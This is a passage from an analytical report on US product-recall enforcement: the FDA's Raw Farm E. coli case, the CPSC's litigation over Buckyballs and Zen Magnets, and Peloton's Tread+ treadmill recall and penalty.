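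Mark McAfee cites 14,000 negative tests, but he also told ProPublica in February that when the farm found pathogens in milk, it used the milk for cheese, unless the pathogen was *Salmonella*. He said cheese is "resistant to pathogens". ProPublica reported that research contradicts him, since harmful bacteria can survive the usual 60 days of ageing, and that the FDA had told the farm to stop the practice two years earlier. If every test since September was negative, the farm had no such milk to divert in those months, but the practice suggests that it was relying on ageing to make contaminated milk safe.

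The FDA then found *E. coli* O157:H7 in Raw Farm cheese, but this did not settle the dispute. On 16 April, two weeks after the recall, the agency reported that one of 19 cheddar samples had tested positive. The cheese had never left the company, and the strain differed from the one in the outbreak. The FDA said the strain matched illnesses from another outbreak in 2025, but none of those patients reported consuming Raw Farm products.

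Mark McAfee said the sample came from young cheese still in storage, which the farm had not yet tested for release, and that ageing would have inactivated the bacteria. The result therefore does not connect Raw Farm to the nine patients, but it does show that this dangerous type of *E. coli* could get into the company's cheese, which Raw Farm had been unwilling to accept.

The FDA ended up more confident than the CDC that Raw Farm was the source. In its final update, on 30 April, the CDC said that Raw Farm products "may have made people sick". In an incident summary published by mid-July, the FDA said that the combined evidence had "confirmed" the company's cheese and milk as the source, although neither agency had reported a matching sample.

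### Why no order came

No public record shows that the FDA sent Raw Farm a section 423 notice. The FDA wrote in its updates that it "recommended" a recall, and Raw Farm mentioned a "request" in its own notices. The agency's report to Congress for fiscal year 2026 should show whether it sent a notice.

If the FDA gave no notice, it could not lawfully have ordered a recall. It is then unclear why the agency did not send a letter, since Kasel and USPlabs had both agreed to recalls within a week of receiving one.

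The legal test probably did not stop the FDA from ordering a recall. It's Recalled's *Raw Farm product recalled over E. coli risk* (2026), a copy of another of the agency's entries, lists the recall as Class I, the FDA's most serious category. That category's definition is close to the harm part of the section 423 test. Adulteration of the cheese was more open to argument without a matching sample, though the FDA did not strictly need one. Patients' records had been enough for its finding of serious harm against USPlabs, where a smaller share of patients had reported using the product.

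The agency's position also improved with time. Its inspectors visited three Raw Farm sites and issued a Form 483, which lists apparent violations, at each. The inspectors cited poorly maintained equipment, a lack of preventive controls and unsanitary handling, which could have helped show that the cheese was adulterated. But the inspections were still under way on 30 March, and the company gave in three days later.

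Raw Farm might also have fought an order, which Triangle never did. Aaron McAfee told The Atlantic that he had asked the FDA for a mandatory recall because he could then appeal. "I was not granted due process," he said. The request was unusual but made sense, because a public warning can get a product pulled from shelves without a hearing, while an order gives the company one. The FDA would have run that hearing itself and probably won. A later court case would have been riskier for the agency, since a judge who required a matching sample could have made the power harder to use in every future outbreak. This may have worried the FDA's lawyers, but that is a guess.

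The company's history makes the FDA's restraint harder to explain. In February 2024 the agencies linked Raw Farm cheddar to ten *E. coli* illnesses. A member of the McAfee family wrote in *FDA Demonstrates Bias Against Raw Milk in Unfounded Raw Cheese Recall* that officials called a meeting at 30 minutes' notice and gave the farm a choice between a voluntary recall and a mandatory one. Raw Farm recalled the cheese the next day. By the family's account, half of the patients denied eating the cheese. If so, the FDA threatened an order on weaker interview evidence than it had in 2026.

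Only the company's side has described that call. If its account is right, the call is a rare visible example of the FDA using its mandatory recall power in conversation, because the agency's report to Congress for that fiscal year shows no notices.

The 2024 recall also showed how little a voluntary recall can bind a company. After ten days, Raw Farm declared the recall "unfounded" and told shops to put the quarantined cheese back on sale (*Recall was UNFOUNDED and is now LIFTED*, 2024). The outbreak eventually reached 11 cases. Under an order, the FDA would have decided when the recall ended.

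The government changed between the two outbreaks. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became Health Secretary in 2025 and oversees the FDA, has been a Raw Farm customer and had called for an end to what he described as the agency's war on raw milk. ProPublica reported that the Biden administration had been about to crack down on the farm when Kennedy took over. Brown and Gardner (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.-favored farm linked to E. coli outbreak resists voluntary recall* that Democratic lawmakers and food-safety advocates worried that politics was holding the FDA back.

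Nobody has published evidence that Kennedy intervened. In a comment on Gumpert's blog post *Here's the likely reason Raw Farm is getting so many people sick*, Mark McAfee denied receiving any protection and complained that the FDA was attacking his cheese "aggressively". He has an interest in saying so, but the FDA did name his brand in a national warning, ask twice for a recall and inspect his premises. Bill Marler, a food-safety lawyer who has sued the farm on behalf of sick children, told the Los Angeles Times that a warning without an order was "completely normal".

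The FDA had also lost about 4,500 employees since January 2025, and industry experts had warned that the cuts were hampering inspections and outbreak investigations. The cuts might explain a slow investigation, but they are a poor explanation for why the FDA didn't send a letter.

The FDA itself has not said why it issued no order. When The Atlantic asked the health department, a spokesperson referred the magazine to the FDA's existing public statements.

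### The April hearing and what followed

At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee on 29 April, Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, pointed to Kennedy's relationship with Raw Farm's chief executive and asked whether the FDA had treated the company differently. Steven Mandernach, who heads the Association of Food and Drug Officials, replied that the agency had seldom used its power to order recalls, but that companies had just as seldom refused a recall during a serious health threat. He called the decision "unusual" and said his association had asked the same question (Henderson, 2026, *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends*).

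None of the four witnesses could answer it. They came from Mandernach's association, a grocery business, a dairy trade body and an environmental group, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Healthier America"* (2026). The FDA sent no one. Raw Farm was a side issue at the hearing, which covered 28 food bills on subjects from food dyes to orange juice. One bill would set testing and recall requirements for infant and toddler food, according to Rep. Sykes' office in *Rep. Sykes' INFANTS Act Advances* (2026). Another would give the FDA unspecified "needed authorities" over human food.

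Congress does not appear to have changed section 423 since then. The Congressional Research Service had suggested that Congress might consider how long a company should have to comply with a request for a voluntary recall. The time limit starts only when the FDA sends a formal notice, so a company can delay acting on an informal request for as long as the agency allows.

The FDA again relied on public warnings in the two refusals of October 2026, over D&M's smoked fish and Darwin's pet food. Neither company has any known connection to Kennedy. This makes it less likely that the FDA was favouring Raw Farm, and more likely that it is generally reluctant to order recalls.

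## Buckyballs and Zen Magnets: recall cases taken to litigation

The FDA could have stopped Raw Farm's sales within days, but the CPSC usually needs a full hearing before it can stop a company's sales. In the summer of 2012, CPSC staff opened cases against two companies that sold small, powerful magnets as desk toys. Maxfield and Oberton, the New York seller of Buckyballs, dissolved five months later, and its former chief executive, Craig Zucker, settled in May 2014. Zen Magnets of Denver fought its case until 2021.

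### What the magnets can do

Buckyballs were magnetic spheres about 5 millimetres across, sold in sets of up to 216, that people arranged into shapes at their desks. The company Maxfield and Oberton launched them in March 2009 and added Buckycubes in 2011. By July 2012 it had sold about 2.86 million sets.

The main danger comes from swallowing more than one magnet. The CPSC staff's *Second Amended Complaint* explains that magnets in the gut can attract each other through its walls and trap the tissue between them. The tissue becomes inflamed, ulcerates and dies, which can leave a hole. Bowel contents may then leak into the abdomen and cause a fatal infection. The first symptoms, such as vomiting and stomach pain, look like an ordinary stomach upset, so parents and doctors may be slow to suspect anything worse.

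The magnets were also very strong for their size. The staff put Buckyballs at 414 to 556 on the flux index, a measure of magnetic strength. The CPSC later proposed limiting any magnet in such a set to 50 if it was small enough to swallow.

In December 2010 a three-year-old girl needed surgery after swallowing eight Buckyballs she found on a refrigerator. A four-year-old boy swallowed three because he thought they were sweets, like the decorations they resembled on his mother's wedding cake. Older children swallowed them by accident while using them to imitate tongue piercings.

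The two sides disagreed about how common such injuries were. When the CPSC sued in July 2012, it knew of more than two dozen cases of people swallowing strong magnets, at least a dozen of them involving Buckyballs. *Statement of Commissioner Marietta S. Robinson on the Order in Maxfield and Oberton Holdings* (2014) cited a staff estimate, based on emergency-room data, of 1,716 injuries from this type of product between 2009 and 2011. Zucker called the risk statistically insignificant and said household cleaning chemicals posed a greater one.

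Both sides had a point. Even the larger estimate is small compared with the millions of sets sold, and it covers other brands too. But the injuries could be severe and hard to spot, and section 15 allows the CPSC to act on rare dangers if they are severe.

### From the first recall to the complaint

The company's first dispute with the CPSC ended in an agreement. It had labelled early sets for ages 13 and over, but the federal standard covered toys for anyone under 14. The CPSC raised the problem in February 2010, and in May the two jointly announced a recall of the sets with the old label. The company changed the age on the label to 14 but did not change the magnets. It later added the warning "Keep Away from All Children!" It also asked shops to sign agreements about where and to whom they would sell the product.

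The company and the CPSC remained on good terms for a while, and in November 2011 they issued a joint video about the danger. The CPSC's chairman, Inez Tenenbaum, praised the company's safety programme during filming, according to the *Complaint* (2013) in the lawsuit that Cause of Action, a non-profit legal group, later filed for Zucker.

But children kept swallowing the magnets, and the CPSC's staff concluded that no warning could prevent it. The magnets were too small to carry a printed warning. Buyers threw away the packaging, and they were unlikely to take apart an elaborate shape each night to put the magnets back in the case. Children also shared loose magnets with friends who had never seen the box. The staff also blamed the company's marketing. Its 2009 advertisements had called Buckyballs an "amazing magnetic toy", and its independent tester had judged them suitable for anyone over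 eight.

The company replied that its product hurt nobody who used it as intended. It pointed out that shops sell balloons, button batteries and drain cleaner with warning labels, although all three injure children.

On 10 July 2012 the staff issued a preliminary determination that the magnets were defective. Zucker says in his lawsuit that this came "without warning", which is hard to accept. He had filed a full report on the product in May at the staff's request, according to CPSC's *Complaint Counsel's Memorandum in Support of Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaints*.

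On the afternoon of 24 July the company offered a new plan, with a child-resistant case, stronger warnings and possibly a bitter-tasting ingredient. The CPSC announced its administrative complaint the next morning. Zucker believed the staff had never read the plan.

Reading the plan would probably not have changed the staff's minds, because they wanted Buckyballs off the market and the plan would have kept them on sale. Buckyballs, Buckycubes and their variants made up about 95% of the company's sales, so it could not agree to the staff's main demand and stay in business. In most recall negotiations the two sides can bargain over the remedy or the wording of the announcement, but here they disagreed about whether the product should be sold at all.

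### The CPSC goes to the shops

Before the agency sued, its staff asked retailers to stop selling the magnets. About eight major retailers did so, according to Law360's *Buckyballs Case Shows What An Uncooperative CPSC Can Do* (2014). Cary Silverman, the lawyer who wrote the article, had filed a motion supporting Zucker on behalf of a small-business lobby.

On 20 July the CPSC's general counsel confirmed in a letter that shops could lawfully keep selling the magnets until the agency obtained a court order or the company agreed to corrective action. But retailers have their own duties under the Consumer Product Safety Act, and a large chain had little reason to defy a safety agency over one novelty product.

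The staff thus got much of the effect of a stop-sale order within about two weeks, without having to prove anything. Senator John Thune later asked why the agency had not gone to court for an injunction. Robert Adler, then the CPSC's acting chairman, replied that the Act allows the agency to seek action from retailers as well as manufacturers, and that the staff had considered this quick and effective (Thune and Adler (2014), in *Questions for the Record*).

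Two former commissioners disagreed with the staff's approach. Nancy Nord had voted to sue the company and Anne Northup had voted against, but both said the agency should have sought an order to stop sales before it approached the shops. That would have given the company a chance to answer the evidence before it lost most of its outlets. It would also have taken longer, and the staff believed children were being injured in the meantime.

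The approach to retailers may have made a settlement harder. Once the shops dropped Buckyballs, the company had less to gain by cooperating. It bought newspaper advertisements, published an open letter to President Obama and asked on its blog whether the CPSC would ban stairs and hot dogs next. It also kept selling online. In September Zucker thanked customers for making a "SaveOnBalls" promotion the company's biggest ever, and extended an offer of 60% off everything.

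That month the CPSC also proposed a rule that would have banned all companies from selling such magnet sets. On 27 December 2012 Maxfield and Oberton dissolved, leaving a trust with a reported $262,000 to pay claims against the company.

In January 2013 the CPSC submitted a claim to the trust for at least $57,057,000. The agency calculated this by multiplying 2.86 million sets by $19.95, the lowest retail price it said it knew of (Wade, 2013, *MOH Liquidating Trust, Proof of Claim*). Both sides later quoted the figure as the $57 million "recall cost".

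The figure is a poor forecast of what a recall would have cost, because it assumes that every buyer would claim a refund. The CPSC's complaint also mentioned ten-magnet sets at $3.50. But the calculation left out sets that cost more than $19.95, sales after July 2012 and the expense of running the recall.

### Could the CPSC make Zucker pay?

In February 2013 CPSC staff asked the administrative law judge, Dean Metry, to add Zucker to the case personally. If they won, he would have to notify shops and customers, refund buyers and reimburse retailers, even though the company that had sold the magnets no longer existed. Zucker's lawyers said the CPSC had never before tried to make a company officer conduct a recall himself.

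The staff relied on the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, under which managers with the authority to prevent a company's offence can be liable for it even if they took no part in it. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in two food and drug cases. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) it upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975) it upheld the conviction of a food distributor's president over a rodent-infested warehouse, even though he had delegated sanitation to others.

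A fireworks case from the 1990s was closer to Zucker's. The government sued two importing companies on the CPSC's behalf, then added Gregory Shelton, who ran them, as a defendant. It argued that he could otherwise escape an injunction by dissolving the companies and starting again under another name. The court found Shelton personally liable, and an appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2002. The staff also cited a 1985 decision that held the main shareholder of an X-ray company liable after the company no longer existed.

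The staff listed evidence that Zucker had controlled Maxfield and Oberton, including his meetings with commissioners, his television interviews, his letters to Congress and a report naming himself as responsible for the company's compliance. In 1980 a court had refused to bind a carpet company's president because the company's breach was accidental and unlikely to recur. The staff argued that Zucker was different because he had sold Buckyballs deliberately and as his main business.

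Zucker first argued that section 15 did not cover him. It allows the CPSC to order a recall by "the manufacturer or any distributor or retailer", and the company, not Zucker, had imported the magnets. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress had made individual directors and officers liable for certain crimes, so it knew how to include them when it wanted to. His lawyers added in *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Determination* (Fleder and Jones, 2013) that the law in *Dotterweich* and *Park* had applied to "any person" who broke it.

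His second argument was that the doctrine holds officers responsible for a company's violations, and that Maxfield and Oberton had committed none. The CPSC's general counsel had confirmed that selling Buckyballs was legal. He also argued that one man without a company could not recall millions of sets sold through thousands of shops, and asked why the staff had not added the company's trust to the case instead. They probably left it out because it held so little money. The CPSC had already filed its claim with the trust, and described the amount it held as "obviously insufficient".

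Judge Metry sided with the staff on 3 May 2013. He recognised that nobody had decided the question under section 15 before, but he gave weight to the timing, because the company had chosen to dissolve after the CPSC charged it with selling hazardous products. He described the case as one of "individual liability in the face of a voluntary corporate dissolution".

The ruling made Zucker a party to the case but did not find him liable. The staff still had to prove that the magnets were a substantial product hazard and that his own role was significant enough to make him liable. Metry later refused to let the staff see personal financial records such as Zucker's retirement savings and life insurance.

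In November 2013 Zucker sued the CPSC in federal court in Maryland. He repeated his arguments about section 15 and alleged that the agency had singled him out for criticising it. His evidence was the staff's list of grounds for adding him to the case, which included his lobbying and interviews. Adler told the Senate that the staff had not retaliated. Speaking for a company is some evidence of running it, so the list does not prove retaliation. But the staff did not need to cite an open letter to the president, because the contracts Zucker had signed and the compliance report he had written were better evidence of control.

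In January 2014, the CPSC asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the parties settled before the court ruled. No court decided whether the CPSC can order an executive to carry out a recall.

Zucker seems to have had the stronger legal argument. Section 15 names the businesses that the CPSC can order to act, and in the fireworks case Shelton's companies had imported goods that were already illegal. The staff's practical concern was still serious. If a recall order applies only to the company, the owners of a small business with one product can avoid the order by closing the business. Zucker's case doesn't show that he dissolved the company to avoid an order, since it had also lost most of its shops and faced a ban on its main products.

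The commissioners also disagreed over how the staff had added Zucker to the case. Commissioner Ann Marie Buerkle objected that they had never voted on it, although the new complaint included the words "issued by order of the Commission" (Buerkle (2014), in *Statement of Commissioner Buerkle on the Zucker Settlement Agreement*). Adler thought the original vote to sue gave the staff enough authority. He said commissioners stay out of trial strategy because they may later have to decide the appeal.

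The CPSC treated the founder of Baby Matters differently. It had also filed a complaint against that company, which made an infant recliner called the Nap Nanny. Baby Matters went out of business too, but its founder did not have to contribute to the settlement's $13,000 publicity fund, according to Crowell & Moring's *Observations from CPSC's Settlement of In re Baby Matters Administrative Action*. The law firm saw many similarities between the cases. One difference was that Baby Matters had stopped trading without dissolving, so the CPSC could still settle with the company.

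### The settlement of May 2014

Zucker agreed to pay $375,000, less than 1% of the $57 million estimate, into a trust that the CPSC controlled. The first $75,000 was for a website and publicity, and the rest was mainly for refunds. He admitted nothing and continued to dispute that the magnets were a substantial product hazard. Under the agreement, the payment was a business expense, not a fine.

The commissioners accepted the deal two to one on 9 May, according to CPSC's *Draft RCA* (2014). Adler voted against it because he thought the sum was "minuscule" compared with the number of sets sold, and because unclaimed money would go back to Zucker. He also wanted to give buyers five years to claim instead of six months.

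CPSC (2014) called the result a "voluntary recall", although it had spent almost two years seeking a mandatory one. The announcement made it illegal for anyone to sell Buckyballs or Buckycubes, including second-hand sets online.

According to Law360, buyers claiming a refund had to return the magnets with a receipt and a sworn statement of where they had bought them and for how much. They could get the full price if they sent back more than half of a set, or 50% if they sent back slightly less than half.

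The CPSC does not appear to have published the number of refunds. When the technology site Gizmodo asked in January 2015, the agency said only that there had been a "modest" number of claims (*The Buckyball Recall Ends Saturday, Get Your Refund Now*). Claims closed that month and the trust dissolved in July. The agency told buyers in its *Buckyballs and Buckycubes Recall Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) that it had no information about the status of any request.

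After paying for publicity, the trust had $300,000 left, enough to refund about 15,000 sets at $19.95 each, or roughly 0.5% of those sold. This is a rough upper limit, since running costs would have reduced the money available, though the trust could have refunded more sets if people had mostly returned the cheapest ones. The true number may have been well below 15,000, because Adler had worried about money going back to Zucker and the CPSC called the claims modest.

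Some buyers could also get their money back from retailers. In April 2013, early in the case against Zucker, six retailers including Barnes & Noble, Brookstone and Bed Bath & Beyond began recalling the magnets they had sold. The CPSC said they had agreed to do so because Maxfield and Oberton had refused. It is unclear how many sets the retailers took back, so the trust's refunds do not fully measure what the CPSC retrieved.

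### Overreach, or the recall the agency had always wanted

Zucker's supporters saw the case as an abuse of power. Silverman argued that the CPSC had effectively closed a business before taking any legal action, then stretched the law to pursue its founder. He noted that the agency had settled for only slightly more than the company had left in its trust. NFIB's *Buckyballs' Lawsuit Highlights Small Businesses Need for Legal Protection* (2014) made a similar complaint on behalf of small firms. In Cause of Action's *Buckyballs founder agrees to product recall in settlement with federal regulators*, Zucker's lawyers said the government had "caved under pressure".

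Commissioner Robinson, who voted for the settlement, noted that it provided everything the staff had sought in the original complaint: a recall, an end to sales, refunds and publicity about the danger. In her view, the case had never been about punishing Zucker. The president of a society of pediatric gastroenterologists also welcomed the recall, saying in a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2014) that the society's members had spent hours removing such magnets from children.

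Robinson was right that the settlement ended legal sales, which protected children in homes that had not yet bought a set, but it did much less about the sets already sold. The CPSC had dropped most of its original demand for refunds and obtained the rest without a ruling that the magnets were defective or that Zucker was responsible. The critics are less convincing when they suggest that the agency invented the danger. Their case is strongest on the agency's methods, since no judge reviewed its approach to retailers and no court reviewed its decision to pursue Zucker.

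The case was expensive for Zucker too. Keller and Heckman's *Consumer Protection Alert* noted that he had spent more on lawyers than on the settlement. The firm also warned other companies to expect similar action against their executives, because a majority of the commissioners seemed to support it.

### Zen Magnets fights on

The CPSC filed its complaint against Zen Magnets in August 2012, less than two weeks after suing Maxfield and Oberton. Judge Metry heard the two cases together with a third, against Star Networks. Zen kept selling its magnets. In February 2013 the CPSC's staff accused it of importing more of the same magnets under a new name, Neoballs, and asked to add Neoballs to the complaint. Star settled in July 2014, leaving Zen as the only one of the three companies to go to a full hearing.

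Metry, who had earlier allowed the CPSC to pursue Zucker, ruled largely in Zen's favour in March 2016. He found that the magnets were not a substantial product hazard when Zen sold them with proper warnings and age recommendations, and he granted the staff relief only for some early sales with inadequate warnings. Maxfield and Oberton might therefore have won at this stage if the company had survived, although its early advertising of Buckyballs as a toy would have counted against it.

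The staff appealed to the commissioners, who reversed Metry's decision in October 2017. The commissioners found that warnings could not make the magnets safe enough and ordered Zen to stop selling them and offer refunds.

By then Zen had won a separate court challenge to the CPSC's general rule on magnet sets. The commissioners adopted the rule in September 2014, and it would have removed products like Zen's from the market whoever sold them. In November 2016 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, struck it down because the CPSC had not adequately explained its findings on costs and benefits.

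The rule also gave Zen an argument about bias. Commissioners had publicly explained their views on the rule, including Adler (2014) and Buerkle (2014), each in a statement titled *Statement on the Final Rule for Magnet Sets*. Zen argued that officials who had already declared such magnets too dangerous to sell could not judge its case fairly.

In June 2018, R. Brooke Jackson, a federal district judge in Colorado, partly agreed. He held that Adler's statement showed he had prejudged the issue and that Adler's participation had denied Zen due process, so he set the recall order aside.

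The Tenth Circuit reversed that ruling in August 2020. Congress gives many agencies the power both to write rules and to decide cases, and the court held that an official who forms views about a product while writing rules may still decide a case about it. Adler's comments on magnets in general did not prove he had a closed mind about the evidence against Zen. The decision makes it harder for a company to disqualify a commissioner, although Leachco later raised a broader objection to the same arrangement.

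The mandatory recall came in August 2021, nine years after the complaint. It covered about 10 million individual magnets, which is not comparable with Maxfield and Oberton's 2.86 million sets because one set could contain 216 magnets.

Another company's voluntary recall had also restricted what Zen could sell. Shortly before Star agreed to recall its magnets, Zen bought a large stock of them and later sold them under its own name. The government sued, and in 2016 a federal judge in Colorado ruled that those sales were illegal. The ban on selling recalled goods applied to Zen even though it had never agreed to Star's recall.

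Zen gained a lot of time by resisting. The CPSC had no recall order against the company for the first five years, and Jackson's ruling then suspended the order for two more. Maxfield and Oberton's case ended in under two years, by which time the company had lost its retailers and dissolved.

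## Peloton's treadmill and the use of public warnings

Peloton, a New York company best known for its exercise bikes, resisted the CPSC for 18 days before announcing a recall, compared with nine years for Zen Magnets. On 17 April 2021 the CPSC issued a unilateral warning about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child had died, and the company announced the recall on 5 May, before the agency had to file a complaint. The CPSC had rarely issued such warnings before, but by 2025 it was issuing more than a hundred a year.

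### What Peloton knew

The Tread+ was a home treadmill with a slatted belt and a 32-inch touchscreen. Peloton sold about 125,000 of them from September 2018, for about $4,295 each, through its website and showrooms. The moving belt could drag a child, a pet or an object under the back of the machine, and could also pull in the adult running on it.

Peloton began receiving reports of such incidents in December 2018. It started moving a warning label to the rear of the machine and studied whether it could add a guard there, according to CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), the settlement that set the company's penalty. But it did not report the incidents to the CPSC, which expects such reports within 24 hours.

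In February 2021 the CPSC's public database received a report about a three-year-old boy with a "significant brain injury". His father had found him trapped under a Tread+, and he had to be resuscitated, according to a letter from Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office. Peloton later said the family expected him to recover fully.

On 3 March Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died after becoming trapped under the treadmill, and it reported the hazard to the CPSC the next day. By then the company had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine, including the death and 13 injuries.

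The CPSC published much lower incident counts at the time. Its April warning cited 39 incidents, and its May recall notice, *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021), cited 72 reports besides the death, 29 of them involving injuries to children. The number of injuries probably rose because owners told Peloton about earlier incidents after its chief executive, John Foley, wrote to them on 18 March. The recall notice still cited fewer than half of the incidents the company already knew about, which is harder to explain. The CPSC may have learned of the rest only when it investigated the late reporting.

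### How the CPSC issued the warning

The CPSC asked for a recall, and Peloton declined. The two sides then spent a week negotiating the wording of a warning, according to Engadget's *Peloton opposes US demand for Tread+ recall following child injuries*, which cited anonymous officials quoted in the Washington Post.

The CPSC and Peloton also argued about privacy. The CPSC wanted contact details for customers who had reported incidents, and Peloton withheld a few because those customers had asked it to. The agency obtained them with a subpoena, which it said in its later settlement with Peloton that the company had "forced" it to issue. Foley said he was proud that Peloton had protected its customers' privacy, according to Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021).

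The CPSC avoided section 6(b)'s 15-day notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety required a quick warning. It still had to include Peloton's comments or a summary of them, so it ended the warning with Peloton's statement that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the Tread+ was safe to use at home.

Robert Adler, who was again the CPSC's acting chairman, called section 6(b) a "gag order". Adler (2021), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall*, said that the agency must often negotiate for weeks before issuing any safety warning, a restriction no other federal health and safety agency faces. On 22 April, Senator Richard Blumenthal and two members of the House announced bills to repeal the section. The section was still in force in March 2025, when the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund described it.

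Companies have reason to defend the rule, since a false alarm can ruin a product and a later correction may not repair the damage. Peloton said it had been trying to correct errors in the draft and had offered a joint announcement. It said the CPSC had unfairly called this a delaying tactic.

The warning came 44 days after Peloton's report. If the officials' account is right, the argument over wording took only about a week of that time, so section 6(b) may not have been the main cause of the delay. Peloton's own silence had lasted more than two years.

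### Peloton's response

In a rebuttal published the same day, Peloton (2021) said owners had no reason to stop using the treadmill if they followed the instructions, which told them to keep children away and to remove a safety key after each workout. The machine would not start without the key. The company said the CPSC's video of a child trapped under a Tread+ showed the kind of accident that removing the key would prevent. It added that the treadmill met every applicable safety standard.

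A Peloton spokesperson also told Good Morning America that only 23 of the 39 incidents involved children. Fifteen involved objects and one a pet.

The safety key was a reasonable safeguard against a child switching on an unattended treadmill. But the CPSC believed at least one child had been hurt while a parent was running, when the key would have been in place. Peloton had also considered a rear guard two years earlier, which suggests it doubted instructions were enough.

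Foley told customers he had "no intention" of stopping sales or recalling the product. Phil Wahba, a Fortune reporter, later called the company's tone unusually belligerent, because companies typically work with the CPSC on a voluntary recall.

### Why Peloton gave in

Nobody has published evidence that the CPSC made a specific threat between the warning and the recall. Adler referred only to "weeks of intense negotiation". Peloton's lawyers would have known that the agency could file an administrative complaint. Holly Froum, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, reminded investors of this two days after the warning.

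A complaint alone was a weak threat because such cases take so long. William Wallace of Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests and reviews products, told the Los Angeles Times (2021) that the CPSC's power to seek mandatory recalls was "functionally unusable". The newspaper's columnist predicted that officials would now leave the decision to consumers, but Peloton agreed to the recall two weeks later.

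The warning probably put more pressure on Peloton than the prospect of a lawsuit did. Peloton sold the Tread+ directly, so the CPSC could not ask big retailers to drop it, as it had with Buckyballs, but the agency could still discourage buyers. Wahba (2021), in *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*, quoted an analyst who expected the warning to deter some customers. Bank of America lowered its share price target for Peloton and said the dispute could slow subscriber growth.

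Bikes brought in about 90% of Peloton's revenue, so lost treadmill sales alone would not have hurt it much. The greater danger was to its brand. Peloton sold expensive machines to people who exercised at home, often with children in the house, and the government was now circulating a video of a child caught under one of them. Consumer Reports publicised the warning the day it came out. Blumenthal said it was clear that the Tread+ "must be recalled".

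The share price is weaker evidence than it first appears. Peloton's shares were down 10% on the afternoon of 19 April, the first trading day after the warning. But *Peloton shares tank after it decides to recall treadmills* (Wahba, 2021) reports that they fell more on the day of the recall, closing down 15%. ISS Securities Class Action Services (2021) put that day's loss at about $4.1 billion of market value. If Peloton recalled the treadmill to support its share price, this failed in the short run. Foley had probably made the fall worse by assuring people that no recall was coming.

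Consumer groups credited public pressure with securing Peloton's cooperation. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission needs stronger enforcement authority*, Teresa Murray of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund said that Peloton cooperated only because the CPSC had been "very loud". These groups have an interest in this explanation because they want the agency to issue more warnings, but the timing fits it, and nothing else on the public record changed as much in those weeks.

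A warning does not always have this effect, as the FDA found with the pet-treat maker Kasel. Peloton was far better known than Kasel and had shareholders and millions of subscribers to reassure.

### The terms of the recall

The commissioners voted to accept the agreement on the morning of 5 May. Peloton had to stop selling and distributing the Tread+ immediately and refund the full price to any owner who returned it by 6 November 2022. Owners who returned it later would get a partial refund.

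Owners who preferred to keep the treadmill could have Peloton move it for free to a room that children and pets could not enter. Peloton also promised a software update that would lock the machine after each use and require a four-digit passcode to restart it.

In the joint announcement (CPSC, 2021), Foley said Peloton had "made a mistake" in its first response to the recall request, and apologised. The company also announced a separate recall of another model, the Tread, because its touchscreen could come loose and fall. Peloton was still working on a repair for the Tread.

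If every owner had accepted the refund offer, Peloton would have had to pay back about $537 million at the treadmill's usual price. This is an upper limit, since many owners would have wanted to keep their treadmills. Peloton's revenue from April to June 2021, the quarter that included the recall, was $937 million, down 25.8% from the quarter before. Front Office Sports said the recall had reduced revenue, though gyms were also reopening after the pandemic.

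The terms were weaker for owners who kept the machine. In April the CPSC had warned that locking the treadmill between workouts would not remove the hazard, because a child could be hurt while an adult was running. The passcode did not prevent such injuries. Moving the treadmill behind a closed door would help, but owners could decline the offer to move it. The agreement did not require a rear guard, although Peloton said it was still working on hardware changes.

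In October 2022, CPSC's *Peloton Extends Full Refund for Consumers with the Recalled Tread+ Treadmill* (2022) announced that owners had another year, until 6 November 2023, to get a full refund. The extension suggests that many people still had the treadmill at home a year and a half after the recall.

### The penalty of January 2023

The recall left open whether Peloton had broken the law by reporting late. In August 2022, the CPSC told Peloton that agency staff believed it had, according to Claims Journal's *Peloton Says CPSC Staff Recommends Civil Penalties Related to Treadmill Recall* (2022). Peloton disagreed but was already in confidential talks with the agency. The Justice Department and other agencies had also opened investigations.

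In January 2023 the CPSC announced a civil penalty of $19,065,000 against Peloton. Of that, $16,025,000 was for failing to report the hazard in time, and $3,040,000 was for distributing 38 recalled treadmills between May and August 2021, some through its own staff and some through delivery firms. The second amount works out to $80,000 per treadmill, more than 18 times the retail price.

Peloton was entitled to refuse the recall in April, and none of the penalty was for that refusal. The company admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had asked its delivery partners to pause deliveries before the recall, and had reported the 38 deliveries to the CPSC after finding them in an internal review. It agreed to run a stricter compliance programme and report on it every year for five years, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023).

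All four commissioners voted for the settlement but disagreed about what it meant. Richard Trumka called for "one of the largest civil penalties in our history" in a statement published by the CPSC, and said the child might still be alive if Peloton had reported on time. The total exceeded the legal maximum for a single violation because the company had committed two kinds of violation. The chair, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, said that a company that knowingly sells dangerous products must be held accountable (*Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Vote to Approve $19.065M Settlement Agreement*, 2023).

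Peter Feldman complained that the agency had no coherent policy on penalties. In July 2022 it had settled with Vornado Air for $7.5 million over space heaters that caught fire. Like Peloton's case, Vornado's involved a death, a similar number of incidents and a failure to report, and Vornado was a repeat offender. Feldman called the Vornado penalty "woefully inadequate" and said he could not explain the difference between the two penalties.

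Feldman's complaint has some merit. Peloton paid $11.565 million more than Vornado, and the recalled treadmills account for only $3.04 million of that. Differences in the evidence could explain the other $8.5 million or so, but Feldman said no one at the agency had stated a principle that would. A company deciding whether to report a hazard therefore cannot easily predict the penalty for not reporting it.

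### Warnings become common

The warning about Peloton's treadmill was one of several that the CPSC issued unilaterally in 2021. That spring, the agency also warned people to stop using Coolster youth all-terrain vehicles, as the National Law Review reported. Such warnings had been very rare until then.

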